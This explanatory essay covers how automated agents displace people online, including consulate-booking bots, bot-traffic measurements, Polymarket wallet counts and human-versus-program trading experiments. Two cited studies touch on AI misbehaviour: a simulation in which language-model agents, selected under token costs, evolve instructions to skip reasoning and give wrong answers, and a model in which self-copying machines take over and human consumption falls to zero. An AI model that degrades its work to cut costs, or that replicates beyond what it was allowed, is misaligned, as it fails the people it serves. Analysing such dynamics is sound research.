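# Why automated agents displace people in online markets and platforms, how to measure it, and which rules can change it

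## How competition can replace people with programs

People compete on many online systems for appointments, sales, jobs, or places near the top of a page. Programs now compete for these too. Where programs win more often than people, their share of the activity tends to grow. Sometimes it grows until few people remain, and sometimes it levels off before then.

Consulate appointments are a simple example. A consulate posts free interview slots on its website and gives each one to whoever clicks first. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes firms whose software watches these sites and books slots under fake names as soon as they appear. When a firm finds a customer, it cancels the fake booking and immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name. Applicants paid up to $500 for slots at the German consulates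 in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The practice has continued. In March 2025, the US Embassy in India said it was cancelling about 2,000 visa appointments made by bots (The Week, *Cancelling about 2 000 visa appointments made by bots*, 2025).

The booking software is an *automated agent*, meaning a program that takes competitive actions (bids, posts, bookings, applications) without a person deciding each one. The firm behind it is the *operator*, the person or company that runs one or more automated agents and keeps the proceeds. A participant's *payoff* is what it gains from competing minus what it spends to take part. For the booking firm, that is customers' fees minus the cost of the software and finding customers; for an applicant, it is the interview minus the hours spent at the screen. The *automated share* is the fraction of a stated quantity that belongs to automated agents. The choice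 of quantity matters because one program can hold most of a month's bookings while people still make up nearly all the visitors to the site.

That share can rise through *selection*, a change in the make-up of a population because some types survive, grow or are copied more than others. For example, the booking firm does well, rents more servers and takes more slots. The share can also rise through *adoption*, where existing participants switch to automation, as when a visa lawyer who used to book by hand for clients buys the software. The consulate's booking log might look the same in both cases, even though the lawyer still has a practice and the applicant whom the booking firm crowded out has no appointment.

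### What spreads, and what goes broke

It isn't obvious whether competition selects programs, strategies, operators or firms. A program can spread as copies of its code. A strategy, such as checking the site every second, can spread across programs that different people wrote, and a patient person can follow it too. An operator can grow or give up, and so can a firm that runs hundreds of programs and also employs people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* sets out a distinction from the philosophy of biology between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which meet the environment as a whole and whose success or failure determines how much copying happens. On a booking site, the code and the strategy are replicators. The operator is the interactor, because the operator pays the bills and closes when they exceed income.

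The number of automated agents can rise while the number of operators falls, as when one firm runs ten thousand copies of a program and drives its rivals out of business. Whether a change is selection or adoption also depends on what is counted. When the visa lawyer buys the software, the change is adoption if we count businesses, because the same business is using a new method, but selection if we count programs, because a successful type has one more copy. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that bots are replacing people needs to specify the unit being counted.

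The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the general conditions for selection. A population evolves, wrote Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, when its members vary, when the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and when parents pass that difference on to their offspring. He left the mechanism of inheritance open. Genes will do, and so will culture, and anything that varies, reproduces and inherits can evolve. (How far this covers AI models themselves is in dispute, though Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that model lineages already replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for resources.)

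A market meets the conditions for natural selection when losers leave and winners are worth copying. Participants vary in whether they book by hand or with software, and the programs vary in speed and in how well they get past the site's checks. Operators that win few slots cannot cover their costs, so they do not survive. Inheritance happens when operators launch more copies of whatever worked last month and newcomers imitate them.

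This scheme describes applicants less well. Someone who needs one visa leaves the site whether or not she gets an appointment, and next month's applicants learn nothing from her. Selection on a booking site therefore acts mostly on operators and their methods, and as a result applicants find no open appointments.

Selection also doesn't require anyone to lose out in absolute terms. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises even though both multiply. A falling human share is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we know that the thing people compete for is in fixed supply. Consulate appointments and readers' attention are, but space on a website often isn't.

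### Economic selection, and why survivors need not be useful

Economists had reached much the same idea earlier. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the difficulty that firms cannot maximise profit when they do not know what their actions will bring. Markets sort them anyway. Firms that realise positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever either of them intended. In Alchian's scheme imitation plays the part of heredity, innovation that of mutation, and positive profits that of natural selection. (His word for the sorting is "adoption", by which he means that the environment adopts the fit; here that is selection.)

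In one of his examples, wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he does not adjust his labour force in response. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour per unit of capital, although no firm has changed anything. An online market could automate in the same way, without any participant deciding to switch from people to programs.

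Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, built this into a fuller theory of the firm. Their basic unit is the routine, an organisation's settled way of doing something. Firms search for better routines when results disappoint, and the market shifts activity towards firms with profitable routines. In their models, part of the change comes from successful firms growing rather than reproducing. They also stressed that routines are hard to copy exactly because they rest largely on tacit knowledge. Programs differ most from the people they compete with in how exactly they can be copied. A clerk who is good at catching cancelled slots can pass the skill on only slowly and imperfectly, whereas the thousandth copy of a program runs just like the original, so software meets Lewontin's third condition almost perfectly.

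None of this shows that the survivors benefit anyone else. Alchian argued that profits go to whoever does better than the actual competition, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Luck can be enough, which he illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with no skill involved. Copying those players would gain an imitator nothing, because a lucky streak can't be passed on. A booking firm in Beirut survives in its market without adding any appointments. It does save its customers hours at the screen, but they need the service largely because the software took the open appointments.

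In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a market in which AI agents could survive without being useful. Populations of twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

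In one version a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers were free but each token (a fragment of text that the model writes) cost one unit. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10%. The surviving instructions told agents to skip the reasoning and answer fast. No agent knew the payment rule or got any feedback, so none could have been gaming it. In a control version, where agents left at random and new ones copied random survivors, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewording the instructions can't explain the collapse. An important artificial feature of the set-up is that no customer could refuse to pay for a wrong answer. Selection should work more as it did in the accuracy version where customers can check what they get,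 but where they can't or don't, accuracy could fall as it did in the token version.

Payment rules can also tie survival to usefulness. In the system that *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes, AI agents earn when their work helps later steps of a task succeed, and those that do so accumulate wealth, last longer and are more likely to seed new variants. At the other extreme, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can perfectly distinguish the machines that copy themselves too readily, these machines take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The same survey also expects real gains from automated agents, since programs that shop on people's behalf could make searching easier and push sellers to compete harder. Such programs would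 spread because they are useful to people. An automated type's growth looks the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the type earns its money from.

### The share equation

How fast does a better-paid type take over? Call the number by which a type's size multiplies in one period its growth factor. Then

new automated share = old automated share × automated growth factor ÷ average growth factor

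where the average weights each type by its share. Take 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are automated, and let the automated ones grow by a factor of 1.2 while the human ones stay level at 1.0. The average factor is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02, and the new share is 0.1 × 1.2 ÷ 1.02, or 11.8%. Counting heads gives the same answer: 120 automated accounts out of 1,020. After ten periods there are about 619 automated accounts beside the same 900 human ones, a share of about 41%. Automated accounts pass one half in the thirteenth period.

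In this example, people fell from nine tenths of the population to under six tenths even though their number stayed the same and no human account closed. Only the ratio of the two growth factors affects the shares, so factors of 0.9 for programs and 0.75 for people would give the same sequence of shares while both groups shrank. *Selection pressure* is the difference in growth that a system's rules and conditions create. A payoff contributes to it only if operators reinvest what they earn or others copy them, so an operator who keeps the profits and stays small adds very little.

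The equation is a step-by-step form of the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff exceeds the population average. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) credits the replicator equation to Taylor and colleagues, who extended work by John Maynard Smith and George Price. The equation fits adoption as well as it fits selection. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) applies it to learners who stay in the population and switch to whatever works better for others. A rising curve that fits the equation therefore cannot show whether people left or changed their methods.

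A type with a constant advantage eventually replaces its competitor. Lewontin pointed out that in pollen competition, no stable mix exists and one type disappears unless the advantage depends on how common each type is. This can happen quickly. In the evening primrose, where one kind of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1, he calculated that the losing gene's frequency would fall tenfold in 2.3 generations.

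But advantages in markets often shrink as more participants acquire them. The first booking program competes only with people booking by hand, while the hundredth competes with ninety-nine other programs for the same slots and the same limited number of applicants able to pay. This effect is called *frequency dependence*: a type's payoff changes as that type becomes more common. Suppose that the automated growth factor is 1.2 minus 0.4 times the automated share, while the human factor stays at 1.0. At a share of 10%, the automated factor is 1.16, so the takeover starts almost as fast as before. At 50%, the automated factor is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, the same as for people, so the share stops changing.

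| Periods elapsed | Automated share, constant factor of 1.2 | Automated share, factor falling with the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 27% |
| 20 | 81% | 41% |
| 30 | 96% | 47% |

The mix is stable against disturbances in either direction. If the automated share jumped to 80%, the factor would drop to 0.88, and the share would fall to about 78% in the next period and keep falling towards one half. An advantage therefore need not lead to complete replacement, but it can. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the advantage runs out only when no people are left. The outcome depends on how steeply the payoff falls as the automated share rises, so that slope needs to be measured.

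Once the share has settled at 50%, automated agents and people grow at the same rate. A researcher who compared their growth rates only then would find no advantage, even though an earlier advantage had raised the agents' share to that level.

Automation can also become more advantageous as it spreads. Hadfield and Koh note that some AI agents may collaborate better with others of their own type, which makes each more valuable as the type becomes common, while other agents may do best by exploiting a common type. If the automated factor is 0.8 plus 0.4 times the automated share, 50% becomes a tipping point instead of a stable point. A share that starts at 49% falls to zero, and one that starts at 51% rises to 100%. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) analyses a case of this kind, in which firms choose between automating work and using AI to assist their workers, and the relative payoff depends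 on what other firms have chosen. Two such markets with identical technology could end up at opposite extremes because they started with different shares.

For any actual market, we therefore need to know how large an advantage programs have at their current share, where it comes from, and whether rules can change it. Consulates have begun to experiment with such rules. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Scheduled Appointment Dates* (2025), one Czech embassy takes visa appointment requests by email during a six-hour window and puts them in random order. A program that responds within a second therefore gains nothing from its speed.

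## Counting automated agents

Two choices largely settle the automated share before anyone starts counting: which activity counts as automated, and which quantity to measure.

Three applicants on a job site use software in different ways. The first asks a chatbot to draft her cover letter, then edits and submits it herself. The second runs a script that sends his CV to every new listing in his town each Monday. The third pays for a service that picks the jobs, writes the letters and applies overnight. The script and the service are automated agents, because no person decides on each application. The first applicant is a person using AI help, and a count that includes her measures how many people use AI. That count could approach 100% on a site where a person still chose and sent every application. Scheduled and fully autonomous programs are also worth counting separately, because a scheduled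 script can't respond to what other applicants do.

Automated agents' share of a platform can be measured in accounts, requests, trades, money or human attention, and the results can differ widely. Deezer, a music streaming service, said in April 2026 that 44% of new uploads were AI-generated, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), but such songs get a far smaller share of the listening. The most useful measure is usually what participants are competing for, which for musicians is listeners.

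### How much web traffic is automated

Nobody can see all of the web's traffic, so the published figures come from companies that each see part of it. The best known are in Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) and Cloudflare's public dashboard, Radar. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) gives Radar's figure for web pages, and TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gives its figure for all requests. HUMAN Security published growth rates rather than the automated share of traffic, so its figure for that share comes from a spokesman's remark in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026).

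| Firm | What it sells | Whose traffic | What it counted | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales, owner of Imperva | Application security, bot blocking | Sites and applications it protects | Web traffic, 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | Content delivery, security, bot management | Millions of customer sites | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | As above | As above | Requests of every kind, June 2026 | 34.8% |
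| HUMAN Security | Bot and fraud defence | A subset of its customers | Traffic it sees, around 2025 | About 50% |
| Fastly | Content delivery, firewalls, bot management | Over 130,000 applications and data interfaces | Requests, January 2026 | 49% |

All four firms sell protection against bots, so high figures help their business. This is a reason to check their definitions, though the figures may still be correct.

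Cloudflare's two figures describe the same network in the same month, but the higher one covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and layout. A person's browser also fetches pictures, scripts and fonts, whereas a crawler (a program that collects pages for a search engine or an AI company) often fetches only the HTML. If these extra requests explain the whole gap between the figures, a person's visit generates about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's.

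In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time in the internet's history. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objected that people still made about two thirds of all requests. The "first time" is doubtful even for HTML requests, because *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reported that people made about 43% of them at the start of 2025 and 47% that December, so bots already had a majority. The blog FlowingData compared Prince's figure with a 30% bot share from nine months earlier and asked whether 90% would come next. The 30% was probably the bot share of all Cloudflare requests, which rose only from 30.1% to 35.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

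The measured share of bot traffic also depends on the mix of customers. Fastly's breakdown by industry implies that bots made about a quarter of requests to travel sites and nearly two thirds of those to advertising-technology firms. Bots made 47% of the requests that Fastly answered from stored copies of popular content and 60% of those that went through to the customer's own server, partly because crawlers request old pages that few people open.

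The firms draw the line between bots and people in different places. According to *Bot classes*, Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99 and treats anything below 30 as automated. Fastly labels 99% of its bot traffic "unwanted", a category that includes both attacks and automation it can't verify. Much of this traffic doesn't compete with people. A search engine's crawler, for example, doesn't book appointments or apply for jobs, so even a perfectly accurate measure of bots' share of web traffic would be poor evidence that programs are displacing people.

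Growth rates also need careful interpretation. HUMAN Security found that automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%, which it describes as eight times faster. If bots made up half of traffic at the end of the year, they made up about 45.5% a year earlier, by the share equation. Traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851%, but it was only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. In the longest series, from Thales, the human share of traffic rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019, then fell to 47% in 2025.

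Some apparent growth in bot traffic comes from changes in how bots are detected. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's bot share rose by about two percentage points, with increases in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day. TechnologyChecker read this as a probable change in classification, since the behaviour of people and bots in unrelated countries rarely changes overnight. Thales counted a rise from 2 million to 25 million blocked AI bot requests a day during 2025, but it also widened its coverage of AI bots that year. An earlier Fastly report put bots at 29% of web traffic in the third quarter of 2025. A rise to 49% by January would be extraordinary if both reports had used the same sample and method.

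Programs can account for most requests without accounting for most visitors. SiliconANGLE describes a shopper who looks at four or five websites for a pair of shoes, while a chatbot doing the same task may search up to 5,000. Suppose 1,000 people each open five pages, and one more person sends a chatbot that opens 5,001. Programs then make most of the requests, but on behalf of only one shopper in 1,001. The effect can matter at lower numbers too. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), an IBM engineer estimates that a research agent runs about 20 searches for one question.

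Every buyer in this example is still a person, and the one with the chatbot has saved herself some work. Few of an agent's page visits are purchases. HUMAN Security found that 77% of AI agents' activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages. The shops' competitors for readers, such as magazines that review shoes, may still lose income, because they earn money when people see their advertisements and a chatbot can read the review without sending anyone to the page.

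### Polymarket's public ledger

A market with a public ledger allows a much better count. On Polymarket, people bet by buying shares in answers to questions such as who will win an election. A share pays a dollar if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Every trade settles on a public blockchain, so an outsider can count all of them. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data firm Bitquery, covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets (the accounts from which people and programs trade) between 1 September 2025 and 19 August 2026.

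Bitquery counted a wallet as automated in a given month if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and its median gap between orders that month was under 60 seconds. A wallet that passed in any month counted as automated for the whole period. About 1 wallet in 200 passed.

| Quantity | Share belonging to round-the-clock wallets |
|---|---|
| Wallets | 0.5% |
| Trades | 63.1% |
| Fees paid | 36.6% |
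| Money traded | 28.3% |
| Money traded in August 2026 | 30.8% |
| Money in August 2026 with such a wallet on at least one side | 48.6% |

The two August figures differ because every trade has two sides. The lower one is the share of trading done by these wallets, and the higher one is the share of money in trades that involved at least one of them. Neither measures profit, and as a group these wallets lost money over the nine days for which Bitquery calculated results.

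The share also varies with how soon a market settles. Round-the-clock wallets accounted for 55% of trading by value in the last 15 minutes before settlement, but 16% when more than a week remained. Someone who bets only on next year's election therefore encounters far less of their trading than the overall figure suggests.

The test can miss programs, because it counts one that stops at night or usually waits two minutes between orders as a person. It always misses a program that places one bet a day. Bitquery calls its count a floor for this reason, but the count probably understates automated wallets much more than automated trades, since the programs it misses tend to be slow. The test also creates part of the contrast between few automated wallets and many automated trades, because only busy wallets can pass it.

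People can also pass this test. Bitquery argues that nobody places orders by hand every minute of a full day, but the test does not require that. Someone who usually trades in quick bursts would qualify by staying up for one day and placing an order every hour, and a team working in shifts might too. A person who leaves dozens of orders at different prices before going to bed could also seem to be awake all night. Bitquery timed each order only once, because a large order can keep filling while its owner sleeps, but it had to use the time of the order's first trade, which is when the order becomes visible on the blockchain.

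Bitquery reports how its results change with its method. Timing every trade would have put 17,329 wallets in the automated group, with 44.1% of the money. Counting wallets only in the months when they passed gives the group 23.9% of the money and 56.5% of the trades. These wallets still make most trades under the stricter count, but their share of the money depends heavily on the method.

Looking for wallets without a Polymarket profile would have been a poor way to find automated agents, even though programs can trade without using the website. Only 9.6% of the wallets that trade around the clock have no profile, compared with 14.6% of all wallets, and 77% of the round-the-clock wallets have a username that somebody chose.

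The number of operators is also unclear, because one operator can run many wallets and the ledger doesn't show who owns them. Bitquery concludes that the trading comes from many operators because the ten largest automated wallets accounted for only about a sixth of the group's trading, but many of the wallets could share an owner.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Any test for automation makes two kinds of mistake, and if we know how often it makes each, we can correct the count. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of automated accounts that the test flags. *Specificity* is the fraction of human accounts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged accounts are a mixture of programs that the test caught and people it flagged by mistake:

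observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of accounts, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true share of automated accounts is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 accounts, about 143 are automated, and the detector catches 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 people. If the platform closed all 200 flagged accounts, 43% of the closed accounts would belong to people.

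Small changes in specificity greatly affect the estimate because people outnumber agents. The true share of agents would be 24% with a specificity of 0.99 and zero with a specificity of 0.8, in which case every flagged account would belong to a person. A negative estimate means the error rates can't be right for that population.

The same detector can also undercount. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, its false positives and false negatives cancel when a third of accounts are automated. It overcounts when the true share is lower than that and undercounts when it is higher. It also understates change, since a ten-point rise in the true share raises the observed share by only seven points.

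On Polymarket the correction matters most for the count of wallets. The test flagged 0.54% of them, so if it wrongly flagged even one human wallet in 200, nearly all the flagged wallets would belong to people. Bitquery did not measure this error rate, but it is probably much lower for a test this strict. If false alarms are negligible but the test catches only half of the automated wallets, the true share is about 1.1%. Correcting the 63% figure for trades would require error rates weighted by trades, because a test can miss half of the automated wallets but very few of their trades.

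A detector's error rates are hard to measure. The usual method is to run the detector on accounts already known to be human or automated, but the resulting rates may not hold for other accounts. False-alarm rates can be substantial in practice. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems mistakenly blocked, in part, 7% to 15% of real traffic.

Researchers have argued for years about how many social media accounts are bots. Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, ran a detector on about 200 million Twitter users who had posted about seven events and classified about 20% as bots. If their detector had the error rates in the example above, the true share would be 14.3%. The estimate covers only accounts that posted about those events, and much of the data predates ChatGPT. Figures for other platforms can be harder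 to assess. SiliconANGLE attributes around 40% of Facebook posts to bots, but it doesn't name the studies, and a share of posts can't be compared with a share of accounts.

Critics doubt that such detectors work well enough to support any precise figure. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a detector used in many academic studies, on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. Its scores were imprecise, particularly for languages other than English, and varied over three months, so the same account could be classified as a bot one month and a person the next. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined why detectors still score so well on standard tests. They found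 that very simple rules scored almost as well on most of the test collections, and that detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others. The detectors seem to rely more on how researchers gathered each collection than on traits that bots share.

Despite these criticisms, a detector that has the same error rates in two groups of accounts can still show which group has more bots, even when both estimated percentages are wrong. But the error rates may well differ if the groups use different languages, and they may change over time as bots start to write more like people.

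A careful count should therefore come with a record of its unit, its definition of automation, its error rates and its period. The unit includes the population, such as all wallets that traded or all accounts that posted about an election. The definition should be exact enough for someone else to repeat the test, and the record should include the sample used to estimate the error rates. For Polymarket, the population would be all wallets that traded from 1 September 2025 to 19 August 2026, and the record would give the share of their trades made by wallets that passed the 24-hour and 60-second tests in at least one month. It would list the error rates as "not measured". Polymarket could start to measure them by asking the owners of a random sample of flagged and unflagged wallets how they trade.

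## Comparing how well people and programs do

To find out whether automated agents do better than people in a market, we have to compare their earnings, not just count the agents. Earnings are hard to compare in a live market because programs and people start with different amounts of money and choose different things to trade. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give a person and a program the same goods and see which earns more.

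### Contests in the laboratory

Most of these experiments use the *continuous double auction*, the mechanism behind most electronic financial exchanges. Buyers post bids and sellers post offers whenever they like, and they trade as soon as a bid matches or exceeds an offer. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to her and each seller what a unit costs him. If a unit is worth 350 to the buyer and costs the seller 150, a trade at 250 earns each of them 100, while a trade at 200 earns the buyer 150 and the seller 50.

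The experimenter can also work out what each trader would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. A trader's *efficiency* is actual earnings as a percentage of that amount. One group can score above 100% only if another scores below 100%.

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first contest of this kind between people and programs, held at IBM. The programs consistently gained more from trade than the people did. Both types of program were simple. One, called Zero-Intelligence Plus or ZIP, adds a profit margin to its costs, so a seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20. It adjusts the margin as it observes the market. Dave Cliff designed ZIP to find out how little intelligence a market needs, not to beat human traders. The other type used recent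 trades to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted.

*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), a review by De Luca, Szostek and colleagues for the British government, reports on six sessions with equal numbers of people and programs. People earned 7,358 on average and programs 10,381, or 41% more. People's efficiency averaged 87.6% and the programs' 102.6%, and people scored lower in every session.

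The 41% gap in earnings probably overstates the programs' skill. Dividing earnings by efficiency implies that, at equilibrium prices, people would have earned about 8,400 and programs about 10,100, so the programs seem to have had better goods to trade. Relative to what each group could have earned, the programs did about 17% better.

De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, matched each person with a program that had the same values or costs. They ran nine sessions, each with six people and six programs. Programs using ZIP earned 9% more than people, and those using two newer strategies earned 23% and 27% more. Some human sellers reduced their own earnings by cutting their prices when they saw low opening trades. One seller tried to wait until prices settled, but the others kept underselling, and most of the best buyers had gone by the time he started trading. None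 of the participants had traded electronically for a living, and the experiment could not show how much of the programs' lead came from speed.

People won some later contests, in which new goods arrived at fixed times. De Luca (2015), in *Why Robots Failed*, traced the reversal to two details of the set-up. First, the programs' trading strategy was set to accept the best available price whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer fell below 15% of their average, although the strategy's designer had specified 1%. With a best bid of 185 and a best offer of 210, the gap is 12.7%, so a buying program with the wrong setting pays 210 at once instead of bidding 186. Second, people could keep several orders open, while each program could keep only one.

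De Luca tested all four combinations in 24 short sessions with students in Madrid. With the 15% setting and one order at a time, the programs earned less than people by 18.4% of the two groups' average profit. Allowing several orders at a time cut the gap to 1.8%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. With the 1% setting, the programs were ahead by about 3.5% under either rule, though the evidence for a lead was weak with one order at a time. Such a contest therefore compares people with particular programs under particular rules, and changing a minor setting can change which group earns more.

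### When speed backfires

*Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which ran 17 versions of the market with 746 students in Wuhan. All the programs used ZIP. Fast ones acted about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds, which gave them about 150 and 30 chances to act in each trading period of two and a half minutes. Each market had six buyers and either six sellers, two (a duopoly) or one (a monopoly).

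In the balanced markets, three people and three programs traded on each side. Each person had a clone, a program in the same role with the same private values. Comparing the two removes luck in who gets the better goods. It also holds the opponents and price swings fixed, since both traded in the same market at the same time. But a clone's earnings can't show how the person would have done if no programs had taken part. Measuring that requires a market with only people. The table gives both comparisons, with earnings as a percentage of the total possible gains to buyers and sellers.

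| Three traders on one side of a market with six sellers | As buyers | As sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People in an all-human market (half of their side's total) | 25.1% | 24.4% |
| People trading alongside fast programs | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Fast programs | 29.9% | 20.0% |

Fast programs earned more than their human counterparts as buyers and less as sellers. Across both roles, programs took 49.9% and people 49.0%. People earned almost exactly what they would have earned with no programs in the market. The fast buying programs' extra income came almost entirely from the fast selling programs, which sold too cheaply early in each period. An automated agent can therefore earn more than a person in the same role without taking income from people.

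The fast buyers' lead also shrank as people gained experience. Peng and colleagues estimate that it started at about 68 units of laboratory money and fell by 9 each period, which would leave very little by the eighth and final period. Slow programs did no better than their human counterparts in these markets, and slow programs that were buyers did slightly worse.

In the other markets, programs traded on one side and people on the other. The shares in each row below can be compared because the traders had the same role and the same goods, but the shares come from different sessions.

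| Traders whose share is shown | If people | If slow programs | If fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers facing six human buyers | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Two sellers facing six human buyers | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% |
| One seller facing six human buyers | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| Six buyers facing six human sellers | 50.2% | 53.4% | 17.5% |
| Six buyers facing two human sellers | 37.1% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
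| Six buyers facing one human seller | 18.3% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

Fast programs did far worse than people in every row, while the differences between people and slow programs were small enough to be due to chance. A monopolist makes money by holding out for a high price, which in theory was 305 in this market. Human monopolists sold at 297 on average and slow programs at 306. Fast programs sold at 242, below the competitive price of 260, because they lowered their prices whenever buyers waited. Human buyers took 65% of the possible gains when the monopolist was a fast program, compared with 18% when it was a person.

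Speed may not be the whole explanation. Fast programs adjusted their prices after rejected offers as well as after trades, while slow programs adjusted only after trades, so the fast ones had more opportunities to concede on price. A fast program built to exploit its monopoly by refusing to lower its price would probably have done much better.

These results look like frequency dependence. When fast programs made up half the buyers, each took about 10% of the possible gains, and when they made up all the buyers, each took about 3%. The comparison isn't clean because the sellers changed too, from a mixture of people and programs to people only. Even so, it would be risky to assume that the advantage a few fast programs have in a mixed market will last as they fill one side of it.

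All these experiments used old, simple strategies against people who were mostly students. They show that programs don't need to be intelligent to beat people at trading, and that programs can lose money by acting fast. But we can't use these results to estimate how large the programs' advantage is in a market where operators choose their own programs and stop using the bad ones.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

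Polymarket's public ledger lets outsiders calculate each wallet's profits and losses. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino (2026) did this for Bloomberg with about two million wallets active since the start of 2025. They counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded or made at least 1,000 trades in total, so a very active person could also be counted as a bot. The wallets counted as bots made $131 million together, and the other wallets lost the same amount.

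Most of the bots lost money too. The gains went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, and were large enough to make the group profitable overall.

A different sample shows the same contrast between the group and its typical member. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks. The median user made 46 trades and lost less than $2. Among the 11% of accounts that made at least 1,000 trades, the typical loss was about $140, while 33% lost over $1,000 and 27% made over $1,000. Pew found its accounts through recent trades in ten popular events, which made frequent traders more likely to be included, so the true median user is probably even less active.

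Researchers at Toronto, HEC Montréal and ESSEC studied a longer period. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that they found 68.8% of 2.4 million users had lost money since 2022 and the top 1% had captured 76.5% of all gains. In the paper itself, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), that group is the top 1% of users who made a profit. If 68.8% of users lost money, the group contains at most about 7,500 accounts, not the 24,000 that BeInCrypto's summary suggests. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), based on a discussion with three of the researchers, says that about 40% of users made money, which is incompatible with 68.8% losing money if both figures cover the same users and period.

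This study ranks users by profit and doesn't separate people from programs, so its figures can't show how much automation helps. The winners mostly posted prices and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders took whatever price was on offer. Market makers, who constantly offer both to buy and to sell, provide a service by letting other people trade immediately. But Investments & Wealth Review reports that the biggest losers were also market makers, so someone who studied only the winners might wrongly conclude that market making is reliably profitable.

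How often a trader is right is also a poor measure of success, because it ignores the price of each share. A share that pays a dollar if an event happens might cost 50 cents early on and 85 cents once the outcome looks likely. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes 5 cents a share on average, while one who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes how Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego found this pattern in 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The bots typically bought more than eight days before a market settled, and casual traders about three days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this difference in timing.

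### A ninefold gap, or almost none

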